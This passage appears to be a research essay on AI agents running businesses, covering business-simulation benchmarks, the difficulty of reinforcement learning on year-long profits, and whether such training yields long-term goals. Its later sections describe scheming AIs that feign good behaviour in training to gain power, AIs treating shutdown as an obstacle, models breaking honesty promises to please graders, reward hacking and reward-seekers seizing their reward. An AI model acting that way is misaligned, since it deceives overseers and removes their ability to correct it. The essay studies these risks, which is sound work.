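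An AI agent could keep a shop open for a year without much long-range planning, because most of the work can be short tasks. In E-Commerce Bench, 72% of the agents' actions were shipping orders, listing stock, withdrawing money or moving to the next day, and less than 1% were price changes.

Running more sites adds another difficulty. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines to manage for 180 simulated days. The machines share a warehouse, so stock sent to a factory is unavailable to a university campus, and each day's visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Four of the five agents earned less than a rule-based program for managing stock. Shi, Li and colleagues found that agents could improve on one measure without growing the business much, because the costs of holding stock and visiting machines used up the gains.

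None of the three benchmarks tested GPT-6 Astra, so their results may already understate what the best agents can do.

### What a simulator with fixed rules can test

Fixed rules let researchers give every agent the same market and see which one handles it best. They are good for testing whether an agent can manage its cash, follow a plan for hundreds of days and spend money now to earn more later. They are much less useful for testing strategy against people who respond in unexpected ways.

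In CEO-Bench, competitors occasionally raise customers' expectations. Each increase is the larger of a random amount and a random share of the agent's own recent improvements. This makes the task considerably harder, but the competitors can't start a price war, hire the agent's best engineers or lobby for a new regulation. An agent that works out how the market behaves can keep using what it has learned, whereas a real rival might notice a successful strategy and find a way to defeat it. Simulators could therefore make AI strategists look better than they would be in practice.

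CEO-Bench's simplifications could also hide some of an AI's advantages. The benchmark represents the company's product with numerical quality scores and leaves out fundraising, so an agent can't invent a new kind of product or persuade investors to pay for it. Both are ways a company might gain the growing resources and technology that Kosoy had in mind.

Real data can make a simulated market more realistic only in the parts they cover. Shi and colleagues built the AutoVend simulation from six months of sales records, and it predicted total sales at 67 machines over eight weeks to within 0.7%. But they chose how strongly customers would respond to prices and didn't test that choice against the records, so an agent's success at setting prices in AutoVend depends partly on their assumptions.

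More importantly, none of the three studies reports a comparison of Barak and Edelman's two firms. Researchers could compare them by giving the same simulated company to an AI alone and to a human manager with AI advisers, then repeating the test over different lengths of time. If Barak and Edelman are right, the AI's advantage should shrink as the period gets longer. The test would be more realistic if other people ran the competing companies and could change their strategies in response.

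### What this means for demand

The simulations give companies little reason to hand over their strategy to AI today. A system that sometimes makes $11 million and sometimes goes bankrupt within 200 days is a poor choice for a company that can't start again. For now, most companies would do better to use AI for work they can check, as Barak and Edelman recommend.

AI agents' performance over long periods could improve quickly. Opus 4.7's best run in CEO-Bench finished with $71,000, while its successor, Opus 4.8, reached $2.4 million. With three runs each, these results are too noisy to establish a trend, but they aren't evidence that agents have reached a limit.

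AI chief executives also wouldn't need to be much better than human ones for companies to buy them. If an AI raised a company's annual profit from $200 million to $206 million, the company might pay $1 million a year for it, even though a rival without one would survive. Barak and Edelman's standard, that companies without long-term AI would fall badly behind, is therefore too high for judging whether companies would buy it. The standard is more relevant to whether humans with short-term AI could resist a takeover.

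Price also affects whether businesses would use AI managers. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model fees. Running a real company would cost more because it involves many more decisions and much more information, but a small business that can't afford a professional manager might still buy a mediocre AI one. AI advisers would also be cheap, so having an AI manage rather than advise would save money mainly because the business wouldn't have to pay a person to consider the advice.

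None of this demand requires an agent with an indefinite goal. CEO-Bench scores an agent on its cash after 500 days, so an agent could get the best possible score without caring what happened to the company afterward. That indifference would be a problem for an owner who wanted to keep the company. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, yet it finished with the second-highest cash total of any model. As with the factory whose agent skipped maintenance, the owner could discourage this by including the value of the remaining customers in the final score.

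## How an AI could be trained on results that take months or years

Chen and colleagues could score agents on 500 days of business because the days were simulated. A developer who wants to reward an agent for a real company's profit has to wait until the company earns it, and reinforcement learning requires many such waits.

### One round of improvement a year

Suppose a developer puts copies of an agent in charge of 10,000 real businesses on 1 January. On 31 December the developer has 10,000 profit figures and can use them to adjust the agent's weights. Finding out how the adjusted agent performs takes another year. Reinforcement learning relies on many rounds of adjustment, because each one leads the agent to try things that the previous version rarely tried. After five years, the developer would have 50,000 results but only five rounds of adjustment.

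If a simulator could run a year of business in ten hours, the developer could fit about 876 rounds into one calendar year, since a year has 8,760 hours.

Adding more real businesses doesn't solve the problem, because it only measures the same version of the agent more precisely. If the businesses started on different days, about 27 of the 10,000 would finish each day, but every result would still depend on decisions going back a year.

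Developers can train a model on results from an older version, but only if that version is recent enough. AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026) summarises a talk by Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, who lead the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning. Chengxi Taylor said that, in their experience, training normally works with data from a version up to eight updates old. If each run took weeks, the model could go through more than eight updates before a single run finished, so training would have to pause until the results came in.

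Carlsmith concludes in *Scheming AIs* that training on many year-long episodes isn't a good strategy, because "there isn't enough time". His example of a long episode is a calendar month, which would still allow only 12 rounds of training a year.

### Which decisions earned the profit

When the result arrives, the developer has to work out which of the agent's decisions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO, a popular algorithm, judges each run against the average of several attempts at the same task. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. If an agent makes 5,000 sensible decisions and signs one disastrous contract, the algorithm makes all 5,001 decisions less likely.

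Over many runs some of these mistakes cancel out, because sensible decisions also appear in the profitable runs, but luck makes this slow. Suppose half of the 10,000 businesses raise their prices in March, and annual profits vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of $100,000. The difference in average profit between the two halves then has a standard error of $2,000, so the price rise has to change profit by about $4,000 to stand out from chance. Good management may consist largely of decisions worth only around $1,000 each, and the developer would need 160,000 businesses to detect the effect of one.

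Records can also be misleading. Imagine an agent that advertises only when a rival is offering discounts, and whose own sales are the same every week. If the record leaves out the rival's discounts, it doesn't show whether the advertising prevented a slump, did nothing or even put customers off. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves more generally that when a record omits something relevant, it may not show even whether an action helped or hurt.

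Zhang also shows how to measure a decision's effect reliably. The developer restores the exact situation in which the agent made the decision, tries an alternative, and runs both versions many times under the same conditions. The average difference between the results is an unbiased estimate of the effect. This is possible in a simulator that saves its state, but a real company can't be restored to an earlier point.

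Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Several rely on the model's own judgment of which actions mattered. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its work and cites the steps it considers critical. Training then compares successful runs with failed ones and gives the cited steps extra weight. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model assesses which actions contributed to a successful outcome after it has happened. These methods help with tasks such as web research. But Zhang points out that a model's opinion about what mattered is only a proxy until someone checks it against what happens when the agent acts differently.

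### Ways to train for a year's profit

The table shows several ways developers could respond to these difficulties and how each would apply to an agent that has to run a company for a year.

| Approach | What developers reward | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| Real long runs | The company's actual profit | A year |
| Simulated years | Profit at the end of the simulation | A simulated year, which may take hours |
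| Value model | Increases in the profit a second model predicts | As short as the time between predictions |
| Judge | A person's or AI's opinion of a decision's long-run effect | Minutes or hours |
| Learning from deployment | Customers' reactions and other results as they arrive | Until the last result that counts |
| Long-run instruction | Success at short tasks, never the year's profit | The length of the short tasks |

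### Real companies

Actual profit is the most accurate reward, because it reflects factors a simulator's designer didn't think of. Its main drawback is the wait, since the developer may have replaced the model by the time its profit figures arrive. The algorithm also learns by comparing good runs with bad ones, so the developer must find companies willing to let an unfinished agent make mistakes.

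Training is difficult even when results take only a few days. In mid-2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert discussed tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, such as scientific experiments, in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. He noted that models usually need many attempts at a problem to learn from it, and that harder real-world problems offer fewer chances to retry or to run attempts in parallel.

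### Simulated years

A simulator can skip the time in which nothing happens. In Fan and colleagues' E-Commerce Bench, for instance, the clock moves forward by a number of simulated minutes each time the agent uses a tool.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) used a simulator to both train and test an agent. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days, and the simulator grades it once, at the end, on how much the value of the business has changed. Some of its mistakes take weeks to show. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant gradually orders less. The agent can prevent this by switching on "cover", which makes up any shortfall with emergency purchases at about two and a half times the normal price.

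Bansal and colleagues trained their model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the final days of a quarter rather than on whole quarters. They restored saved games that stronger models had played, each from a morning between day 60 and day 85, so an episode covered between 5 and 30 simulated days. The model played each restored game to the end four times. An attempt earned a reward of one if it finished with more profit than the original game, and zero otherwise. In half of the 16 groups of four attempts, all four earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no difference in reward to learn from.

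Bansal and colleagues tested the model after only four updates, on a business it had never seen. It was much more consistent than before training, switching off its customers' cover an average of once per quarter instead of 5.8 times. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. The average loss shrank by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, so this change could easily be due to chance.

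When Bansal and colleagues instead rewarded the model in proportion to its profit, and counted a crashed run as a loss of about $65,000, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%. With the simpler reward, it was 94%. They think the crash penalty is a plausible explanation. Suppose one run crashes and the other three each lose $20,000. The algorithm compares each run with the average of the other three, so each surviving run scores $15,000 above that average, and training reinforces three runs that lost money.

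The agent's thinking time also limits how fast a simulator can run. In the wholesale business, GPT-6 Astra called its model about 26 times per simulated day. At that rate, a simulated year would take more than 9,000 calls, and finishing it in ten hours would leave less than four seconds per call. If a simulated year took four days instead, there would still be time for about 90 rounds of training a year, compared with one in real time.

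More seriously, an agent trained in a simulator can learn to rely on its simplified customers and rivals, which already limit simulators as tests. Developers can replay real history instead. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, agents bet on a past season of Premier League football, starting with £100,000. Every leading model the company tested lost money on average. Replaying history works well for betting because a simulated bet can't change who won the match. It would be much less useful for teaching an agent to set prices, since a company's records don't show what customers would have done at prices the company never charged.

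### Predicting how the year will end

A developer can avoid waiting until December for the final result by training a second model, called a value model or critic, to predict it. Suppose the value model predicts that the company will make $50,000 this year. On 3 March the agent signs a contract with a new supplier, and the prediction rises to $58,000. Training can then make that choice more likely the same day by using the new prediction in place of the final result, a method researchers call bootstrapping.

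The method also helps with credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed to the result. If the value model first predicts a profit of $50,000 and the company eventually makes $70,000, the changes in the prediction over the year add up to $20,000. An accurate value model therefore divides that $20,000 among the events of the year instead of giving every decision an equal share.

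It is hard to make a value model accurate, because it has to learn what leads to a good year from years that have already finished, and data on those is scarce. It may do reasonably well while the agent runs the company much as earlier managers did, but badly when the agent tries something new. An agent could also learn to create situations that the value model overrates. According to *GraphHCA*, value models for large language models are expensive to train, and rare rewards make this especially hard. In unpublished work on maths, Ross Taylor's team at Meta gave its value model a head start by building it from a model that already predicted whether answers were correct. This would be harder to do for companies, because maths has plenty of checked answers to train on, while few people have thousands of complete company histories.

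Bootstrapping can make the episode much shorter than the period the developer cares about. If training uses the March prediction and never corrects it with December's profit, nothing that happened after March affects the agent's reward for the contract. Carlsmith's definition of an episode excludes consequences that were only predicted, though he admits the boundary is tricky. By that definition, a developer could use one-day episodes to train an agent to pursue a year's profit.

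### Asking a judge

A developer can train a model on a person's or an AI's judgement of whether each decision looks good for the company in the long run, instead of on past results. Carlsmith describes rewarding an agent in the short term for actions that seem likely to maximise long-term profit. The judge can assess a ten-year plan as quickly as a one-week plan, so this method can handle goals far too distant for any simulator or experiment. Carlsmith compares the method to process-based feedback, in which reward depends on a judgement of the action or plan itself, without waiting for results, but here the judge may also consider any results that arrive soon enough to be useful.

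The agent might learn to impress the judge rather than help the company. Carlsmith also worries that a judge may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but overlook the harm it will do to other people. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account.

Bansal and colleagues had a related problem before they trained on longer stretches. They rewarded the model for individual decisions about how many onions to order, using a formula that compared each order with a fixed buying rule. The model's scores rose, but its profit over 90 days fell. Larger onion orders took up storage space and cash needed for other products, and the formula covered only onions. A good human judge might have noticed this, but only by understanding the whole business.

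Companies are trying to make judges more reliable. In AI Engineer's *Rethinking Environments for Long Horizon Work* (2026), Rayan Garg and his co-founder at Theta Software, which builds training environments, suggest giving the judge read-only access to the system an agent has worked on. If the agent says it has repaired a website, the judge can then check whether the site works. They also suggest marking long tasks like an exam, where a student who gets the first part wrong can still earn marks for reasoning correctly from the wrong answer. Both ideas help a judge assess finished work, but the judge still wouldn't know what the company's profit will be next year.

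### Learning from customers

Once companies are using an agent, its everyday work produces real results that developers could train on. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI labs are wasting their most valuable data by not training on these results.

Existing methods of this kind tend to use quick reactions. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns users' replies and error messages into rewards. If a user corrects a mistake, training can use the correction immediately, and the episode lasts only until that message. To train on a customer who cancels after a year, the developer would have to trace the cancellation back to something a much older version of the agent did.

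An agent working with real customers also gets only one attempt at each situation. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, but Raymond Feng of the company Applied Compute explains in AI Engineer's *Learning on the job* (2026) that developers have trouble reproducing the conditions of a real interaction. For example, they can't replay a customer's complaint eight times so that the agent can try eight replies.

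Lambert thinks building a model that keeps learning from experience, as people do, would require a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule. He also doubts it would be a good thing, and compares it to social media feeds that learn what keeps each user watching. He expects developers to release updated models more often, which might look like continual learning to customers. In The Transcript Desk's 2026 interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who leads the company's work on training models after their initial stage, calls continual learning one of AI's biggest unsolved problems.

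### Training on short tasks and asking for long-run results

The remaining option is to skip training on long-run results. A developer trains a model on tasks that take minutes or hours, and a customer then tells it to maximise their company's profit over the next year. Software around the model keeps it going by giving it tools, saving its notes and restarting it each day.

Carlsmith expects the shortage of time to push AI development in this direction. He suggests that the best way to get an AI to pursue next year's profit may be to build a "language model agent", which uses trained models as components. Its users set the long-term goal, and nobody directly trains the whole agent on whether it achieves that goal.

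The laboratories already appear to be relying on something like this. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, they are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills, including the ability to make progress for weeks on an open-ended problem. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research, a tool that investigates questions on the web, on real-world tasks involving a browser and code, with the same methods as an earlier reasoning model. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the model more reliable at the individual parts of a long investigation, and that it combines those parts through prompting and extra running time.

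Bansal and colleagues tested 16 leading models, and only three made more money on average than a fixed buying rule. The models often recognised a problem but did too little about it. Nine of them wrote down demand forecasts in 136 cases, and in 107 of those cases they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. In 26 runs, Grok 4.7 noted that its short deliveries were making customers order less, but it never responded by protecting all its customers within three days. Training on short tasks may explain this weakness, because such tasks give a model little practice in acting on a problem whose effects will appear weeks later, but the developers haven't said what they trained these models on.

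Better instructions can also improve long-run results substantially. On the business that Bansal and colleagues used for development, the untrained Qwen model lost an average of $8,599 per quarter with basic instructions. With improved instructions, which told it to protect every customer from the first day and limited how much stock it could hold, it made $1,216. After training, it made $2,419, but that difference is well within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the instructions, because the researchers refined them on this same business and part of the gain came from fewer crashed runs. The model also received only four training updates, which is very little. Still, the results suggest that a company wanting better long-run performance might do better to rewrite an agent's instructions than to spend months training it.

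### The market for training environments

A new industry does much of the work of creating training tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups in early 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI about "environments", the simulated workplaces in which models practise. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the task might be to summarise a company's revenue by region. An automatic grader then compares the model's result with a correct one.

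Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. A convincing simulation of a whole company would presumably cost more, because its customers and rivals would have to respond sensibly to whatever the agent did. But money may not be the main obstacle. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and development computing at around $19 billion.

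Barber and Denain found growing interest in "longer-horizon" tasks. But one founder who called long horizons the future gave the example of an agent that works through several browser tabs and then submits something. Theta's finance tasks are more demanding and take people 15 hours on average. Both are much shorter than running a company for a year.

Longer tasks are also harder to turn into useful training. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since a model that always fails has no success to learn from. Suppose a task requires 100 correct decisions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the task in about 0.6% of attempts, and nearly half of all batches of 128 attempts will contain no success. Developers can avoid this by giving credit for partial success, but then they need a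 grader that can tell which partial successes are worth rewarding.

The interviewees' greatest concern was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by looking up the solution. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for this. In a simulated year of business, a model would have many more opportunities to find a flaw, and the people checking its work would have much more to read.

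### How long training episodes are now

In mid-2025, Lambert wrote that models generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per answer when training on maths and coding problems. He said the next generation of training would involve 1 million to 100 million tokens. Zhang reports that agents in training now take 10 to more than 100 turns per task and routinely use a total of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

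At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a model would take less than three hours to produce 500,000 tokens and more than three weeks to produce 100 million. At the upper end of Lambert's range, training would therefore again have to wait weeks for a result, even with no customers or experiments to wait for, unless the model worked faster or divided the task among several copies.

Researchers disagree about whether simply extending current methods will work. Lambert notes that many people once expected maths and coding to require feedback on each step, but rewarding only the final answer worked better. The same could happen with much longer tasks. But he thinks rarer rewards give a model more opportunity to learn hidden bad habits, and he compares the problem to complex robotics, where training on the final result alone isn't the leading method. On balance he is slightly pessimistic. Kourabi and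 Patel (2026) argue in *rl environments and rl for science* that using more computing power for reinforcement learning has produced major gains in ability, and that laboratories are intensely focused on increasing it further. Neither view settles how far into the future the rewards will reach, because a laboratory can use the extra computing power for more short tasks.

The leading laboratories haven't disclosed how long their longest training episodes are. Some smaller developers are more open. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, for example, released the model described in *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* with its full training recipe and many of its environments. When a reader of Interconnects asked how laboratories were handling episodes of more than a million tokens, the reply began, "Honestly, I don't know exactly what they're doing." Outsiders can measure whether a model can do a week's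 work, but they can't tell whether its developer ever rewarded it for something that happened a week after it acted.

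## What goals such training produces

Suppose a developer overcomes these difficulties and rewards the profit agent every 31 December for the full year's results, and the agent gets good at running companies. As with the simulated shop, several goals could have produced the same results. The agent may also have no goal about the future, only a large set of habits that make money.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates how likely training is to produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed AI somewhat more capable than people, trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode, so he examines in detail how an AI could acquire one.

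### Why a goal might end when the rewards do

Nothing that happens after the last reward can affect an AI's weights. If the profit agent gives up $10,000 of December profit to earn $50,000 in January, its reward falls and training makes that choice less likely. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It might calculate that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends the time writing a passionate letter asking the world to work on it. Training would penalise the letter even if it later led to a solution.

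This argument is as strong for a year-long episode as for a five-minute one. But training penalizes a goal that extends beyond the episode only when pursuing it lowers the AI's reward. Such cases may be rare, because good management this year usually helps next year too.

Developers can deliberately make an AI choose between gains now and larger gains after the training episode. Carlsmith imagines an AI that learned to collect gold coins in training and now wants as many as possible over all time. Its developers could offer it more coins after the episode if it gives up coins now, and penalise it for accepting. This should train away the long-term goal as long as the AI doesn't know it is in training. Once it knows, it might refuse the offer so that developers don't change its goal, and it would then look just like an AI that only wants coins now.

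Developers could also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could "cooperate" by accepting a slightly lower reward one day, which made the next day's rewards much higher. The learning algorithm ignored future days, so the agent should have learned not to cooperate. Three of the five agents in the published plots learned this, but the other two came to cooperate almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith attributes this to the algorithm judging each action by its average past reward. Agents that often cooperated had more high-reward days, so the algorithm credited cooperation with those rewards.

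Choosing between agents can have a similar effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developer keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the final one, even if the developer thinks of each game as a separate episode. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be much weaker than direct training in some cases. Still, a company that trained agents on single days and kept the version whose clients did best over a year would be selecting for results beyond a single day.

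### Why a goal might run past the rewards

An AI's goals may not have time limits by default. If an AI has learned to solve maths problems and is given five minutes for one, it might still care whether someone solves it after the time is up. Carlsmith suggests that making an AI indifferent to everything after a certain time would take extra work, which developers might not know how to do.

Many goals can be completed, though. An AI that wants to solve a problem has nothing left to do once it has solved it, and one that only wants its answer to be honest needn't care about the answer's consequences. The argument that an AI would have reasons to seize power is stronger for goals such as profit or growth, which are never finished. Buyers would give these goals to an agent running a company.

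Developers have had some success in training AI agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in simple grid worlds. The agents learned to choose among the available run lengths nearly at random, while performing almost as well as possible for whichever length they got. These results are encouraging, but they come from environments far simpler than a company.

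#### Calendar time and model time

During training, an AI might measure time in simulated days, tokens or, in one of Carlsmith's examples, the 100 clicks and keystrokes it can use for a task, rather than by the calendar. Suppose developers train the profit agent in a simulator that runs 365 business days in four days of computing, and the agent learns to care about the next 365 business days. In a real company, its goal would extend about 90 times further into the future than any consequence that affected its training. Because Carlsmith defines episodes by calendar time, this is a beyond-episode goal, even though it is what the developers wanted.

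Carlsmith has a "general sense" that this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it respects a limit in calendar time. That seems right, but a goal measured in other units could also end sooner. For example, an agent that cared about its next 500,000 tokens would reach that limit sooner on faster computers. The goal has a limit in either case, so this argument gives little reason to expect one without a limit.

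#### Habits from long episodes

Carlsmith says he has "some intuition" that training on long episodes makes an AI more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. His most concrete reason is that an AI trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at predicting what will happen weeks later and acting on those predictions. If its goals are not cleanly separate from its habits and beliefs, this practice might make it easier for training to produce a schemer. He considers it especially speculative that such an AI would also think more about events after the episode.

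He also has a "very hazy" intuition that an AI trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He doesn't know how to justify it. Even if training favours simple goals, he doesn't see why a limit of five minutes would be much simpler than a limit of a month.

These intuitions deserve only modest weight, because an AI can use its skill at predicting distant events to pursue a short-term goal, like the agent that had to choose where to bury chemical waste.

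#### Judges who can't tell goals apart

Developers who reward an agent based on a judge's opinion of its long-run effects are deliberately trying to give it a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after the training episode ends. The length of the episode then does not limit how far ahead the goal extends.

Suppose one agent wants a company to prosper in three years and another wants it to grow forever. Both might propose the same factory and get the same score from a judge. Carlsmith thinks a judge's estimates would probably be noisier than rewards based on real results, which would make it easier to give an AI the wrong long-run goal by accident. Waiting three years for real results would remove some of this noise, but it wouldn't necessarily distinguish between these two agents.

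This argument is stronger than the one about habits because it identifies information the judge lacks. But it assumes that the agent learns to care about the company and not just about impressing the judge, a goal that could end as soon as the agent is graded.

#### Reflection and gradual change

An AI could also develop longer-term goals by reflecting on what it wants. It might leave training with a mix of impulses towards profit, then decide that it really wants as much profit as possible over all time. Some people have come to very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith doubts that this is strong evidence about AIs, since plenty of people do difficult work without this kind of reflection, and many who do reflect still choose short-term goals. He worries that AI safety researchers who care about the distant future assume that any rational mind would come to share their concern.

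Training might directly extend a goal's time horizon. Suppose an AI's curiosity about whatever it is working on sometimes distracts it and reduces its reward. If it became curious about the whole future instead, it might work hard in training so that it could satisfy its curiosity later, which would increase its reward. But training changes the weights in tiny steps, and making the AI curious about a slightly longer period might not increase its reward. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny adjustments to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him devoted to the distant future. He is sceptical that training would extend goals this way but doesn't rule it out, because people have also wrongly thought that eyes couldn't evolve through small improvements.

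### Whether long tasks require an AI to want anything

The profit agent might not have such a goal. Carlsmith points out that a bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts might fail in another market. The profit agent could similarly rely on thousands of useful reflexes without choosing plans for their effect on the year's profit. Carlsmith expects even fairly advanced AIs to be somewhat like this, but he doesn't find that very reassuring, because people are like this too and still seek power.

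The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks reflexes won't be enough for hard, long tasks. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) defines "wanting" by behaviour, so an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. It would start to make sense to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

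Large projects run into unforeseen problems, and an AI that changed its aim whenever this happened would rarely finish them. Soares therefore says it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AIs to master such projects without wanting more things, in the sense of sticking to an aim when problems arise. He adds, with less argument, that an AI needn't want the outcome its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people wanted good food and friends, and later invented birth control. An AI that had become very good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

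Christiano objected that a system could be good at working out how to achieve a result without wanting that result. It would answer equally well if asked how to achieve a different one. He said that arguments for AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, but users can change what this kind of system pursues by changing the prompt.

Another commenter imagined an AI working on a six-month objective while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The AI might want only to please the rater, just as a company can complete a long project while its employees mainly want to satisfy their bosses. When someone replied that those employees still want something, the commenter agreed but doubted that they needed to want anything long-term, and said that how dangerous a goal is depends a lot on how long-term it is.

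A defender of Soares replied that an AI that wants whatever its prompt asks for still wants something. Whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question, and he agreed that doing so could become harder after a lot of reinforcement learning.

Soares's argument makes it less plausible that a very capable profit agent would have no goals. Today's agents often fall short of his standard. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, for example, some models recognised problems but did too little about them. An agent that reliably fixed such problems all year would be acting as if it wanted that year's profit. But this doesn't imply that it would want anything after the year ended, since an agent can pursue a goal relentlessly until a deadline and then stop.

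### From imitating text to pursuing outcomes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. Its predictions can't change that text, so training never rewards the model for making the future easier to predict. Carlsmith notes that this training does push a model to prepare for later words, but that is different from influencing them. The resulting model is mostly an imitator, which might write like someone who craves power but has no reason of its own to gather computing power to improve its predictions.

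According to a 2026 argument, reinforcement learning will gradually erode this imitation because it rewards actions for their consequences. The size of the effect depends on what share of computing power developers spend on reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are, and how much open-ended problem-solving they involve. Length matters because an action in a very short task has little time to affect anything else, while much of an action's value in a long task may come from making later steps easier. Training on long tasks therefore encourages the AI to judge actions by their consequences.

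What a model learns by imitation partly persists through reinforcement learning. The imitation training comes first, it seems to shape models more strongly, and imitating a decent person rarely makes a model worse at maths. Developers may therefore be able to do a fair amount of reinforcement learning before a model becomes dangerous. According to the argument, they will go further anyway, because AIs that pursue outcomes are so useful. The argument plausibly explains how an AI could come to care about outcomes, but not why its goal would extend past the last reward.

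*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to express power-seeking reasoning. It studied 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model, from different stages of its training. Each version responded to the same 76 prompts about situations such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI judged whether each response contained power-seeking reasoning.

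| Stage of training | Responses with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final version expressed less of this reasoning than the first. This counts against the idea that every extra step of reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power.

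It isn't a good test of the argument about long tasks, however, because this training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. The measurements are also uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, part of the fall could come from responses being cut off before they reached a conclusion.

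### AIs that want a high score or want to be chosen

In his exchange with Soares, Christiano suggested instead that a system which gets high reward in many situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that goes along with it. There is now experimental evidence for this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training.

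They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a copy did what its documents described the grader as rewarding, this suggested it was trying to please the grader.

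A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Training therefore made the model much more responsive to what it thought would be rewarded.

The experiment can't show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to achieve something later. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up article by members of the team, today's models probably seek to please the grader "without ulterior motives". The article proposes testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goal and seeing whether it still tries to please them.

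Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety group, argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, so are AIs with closely related goals. "Fitness" here means success at being reinforced or selected. These are idealised types, and a real AI could be a mixture of them:

| Type of AI | What it wants | How far ahead it cares |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward in the current episode | Until the episode ends |
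| Return-on-the-action seeker | Strong reinforcement of its current action | Until the last reward that affects that action |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the AI that does the work after training | Through its deployment |
| Schemer | Something it can get by having influence later | Possibly decades |

Schemers have to work out repeatedly that good performance serves their long-term goal. During training, they might never use the part of this reasoning that would lead them to stop performing well when another plan would serve their goal better. Redwood Research suggests that this part could gradually disappear or never form, leaving an AI that simply wants to do well in training.

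The "return" on an action is the total of the rewards that follow it, often with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Training can therefore make an AI give little weight to the end of an episode without setting any deadline. But language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, and each action's return then equals that reward.

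#### When a wish for reward becomes long-term

Redwood Research thinks the key question is how long a reward-seeker believes its episode will last once it can do serious damage. An AI that expects its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to have time for a takeover, but one that regards its entire deployment as a single episode might. Training the profit agent on year-long episodes could therefore give it a year to seize control of its own reward, even if it cared about nothing that happened after the episode. Carlsmith makes the same point about month-long episodes.

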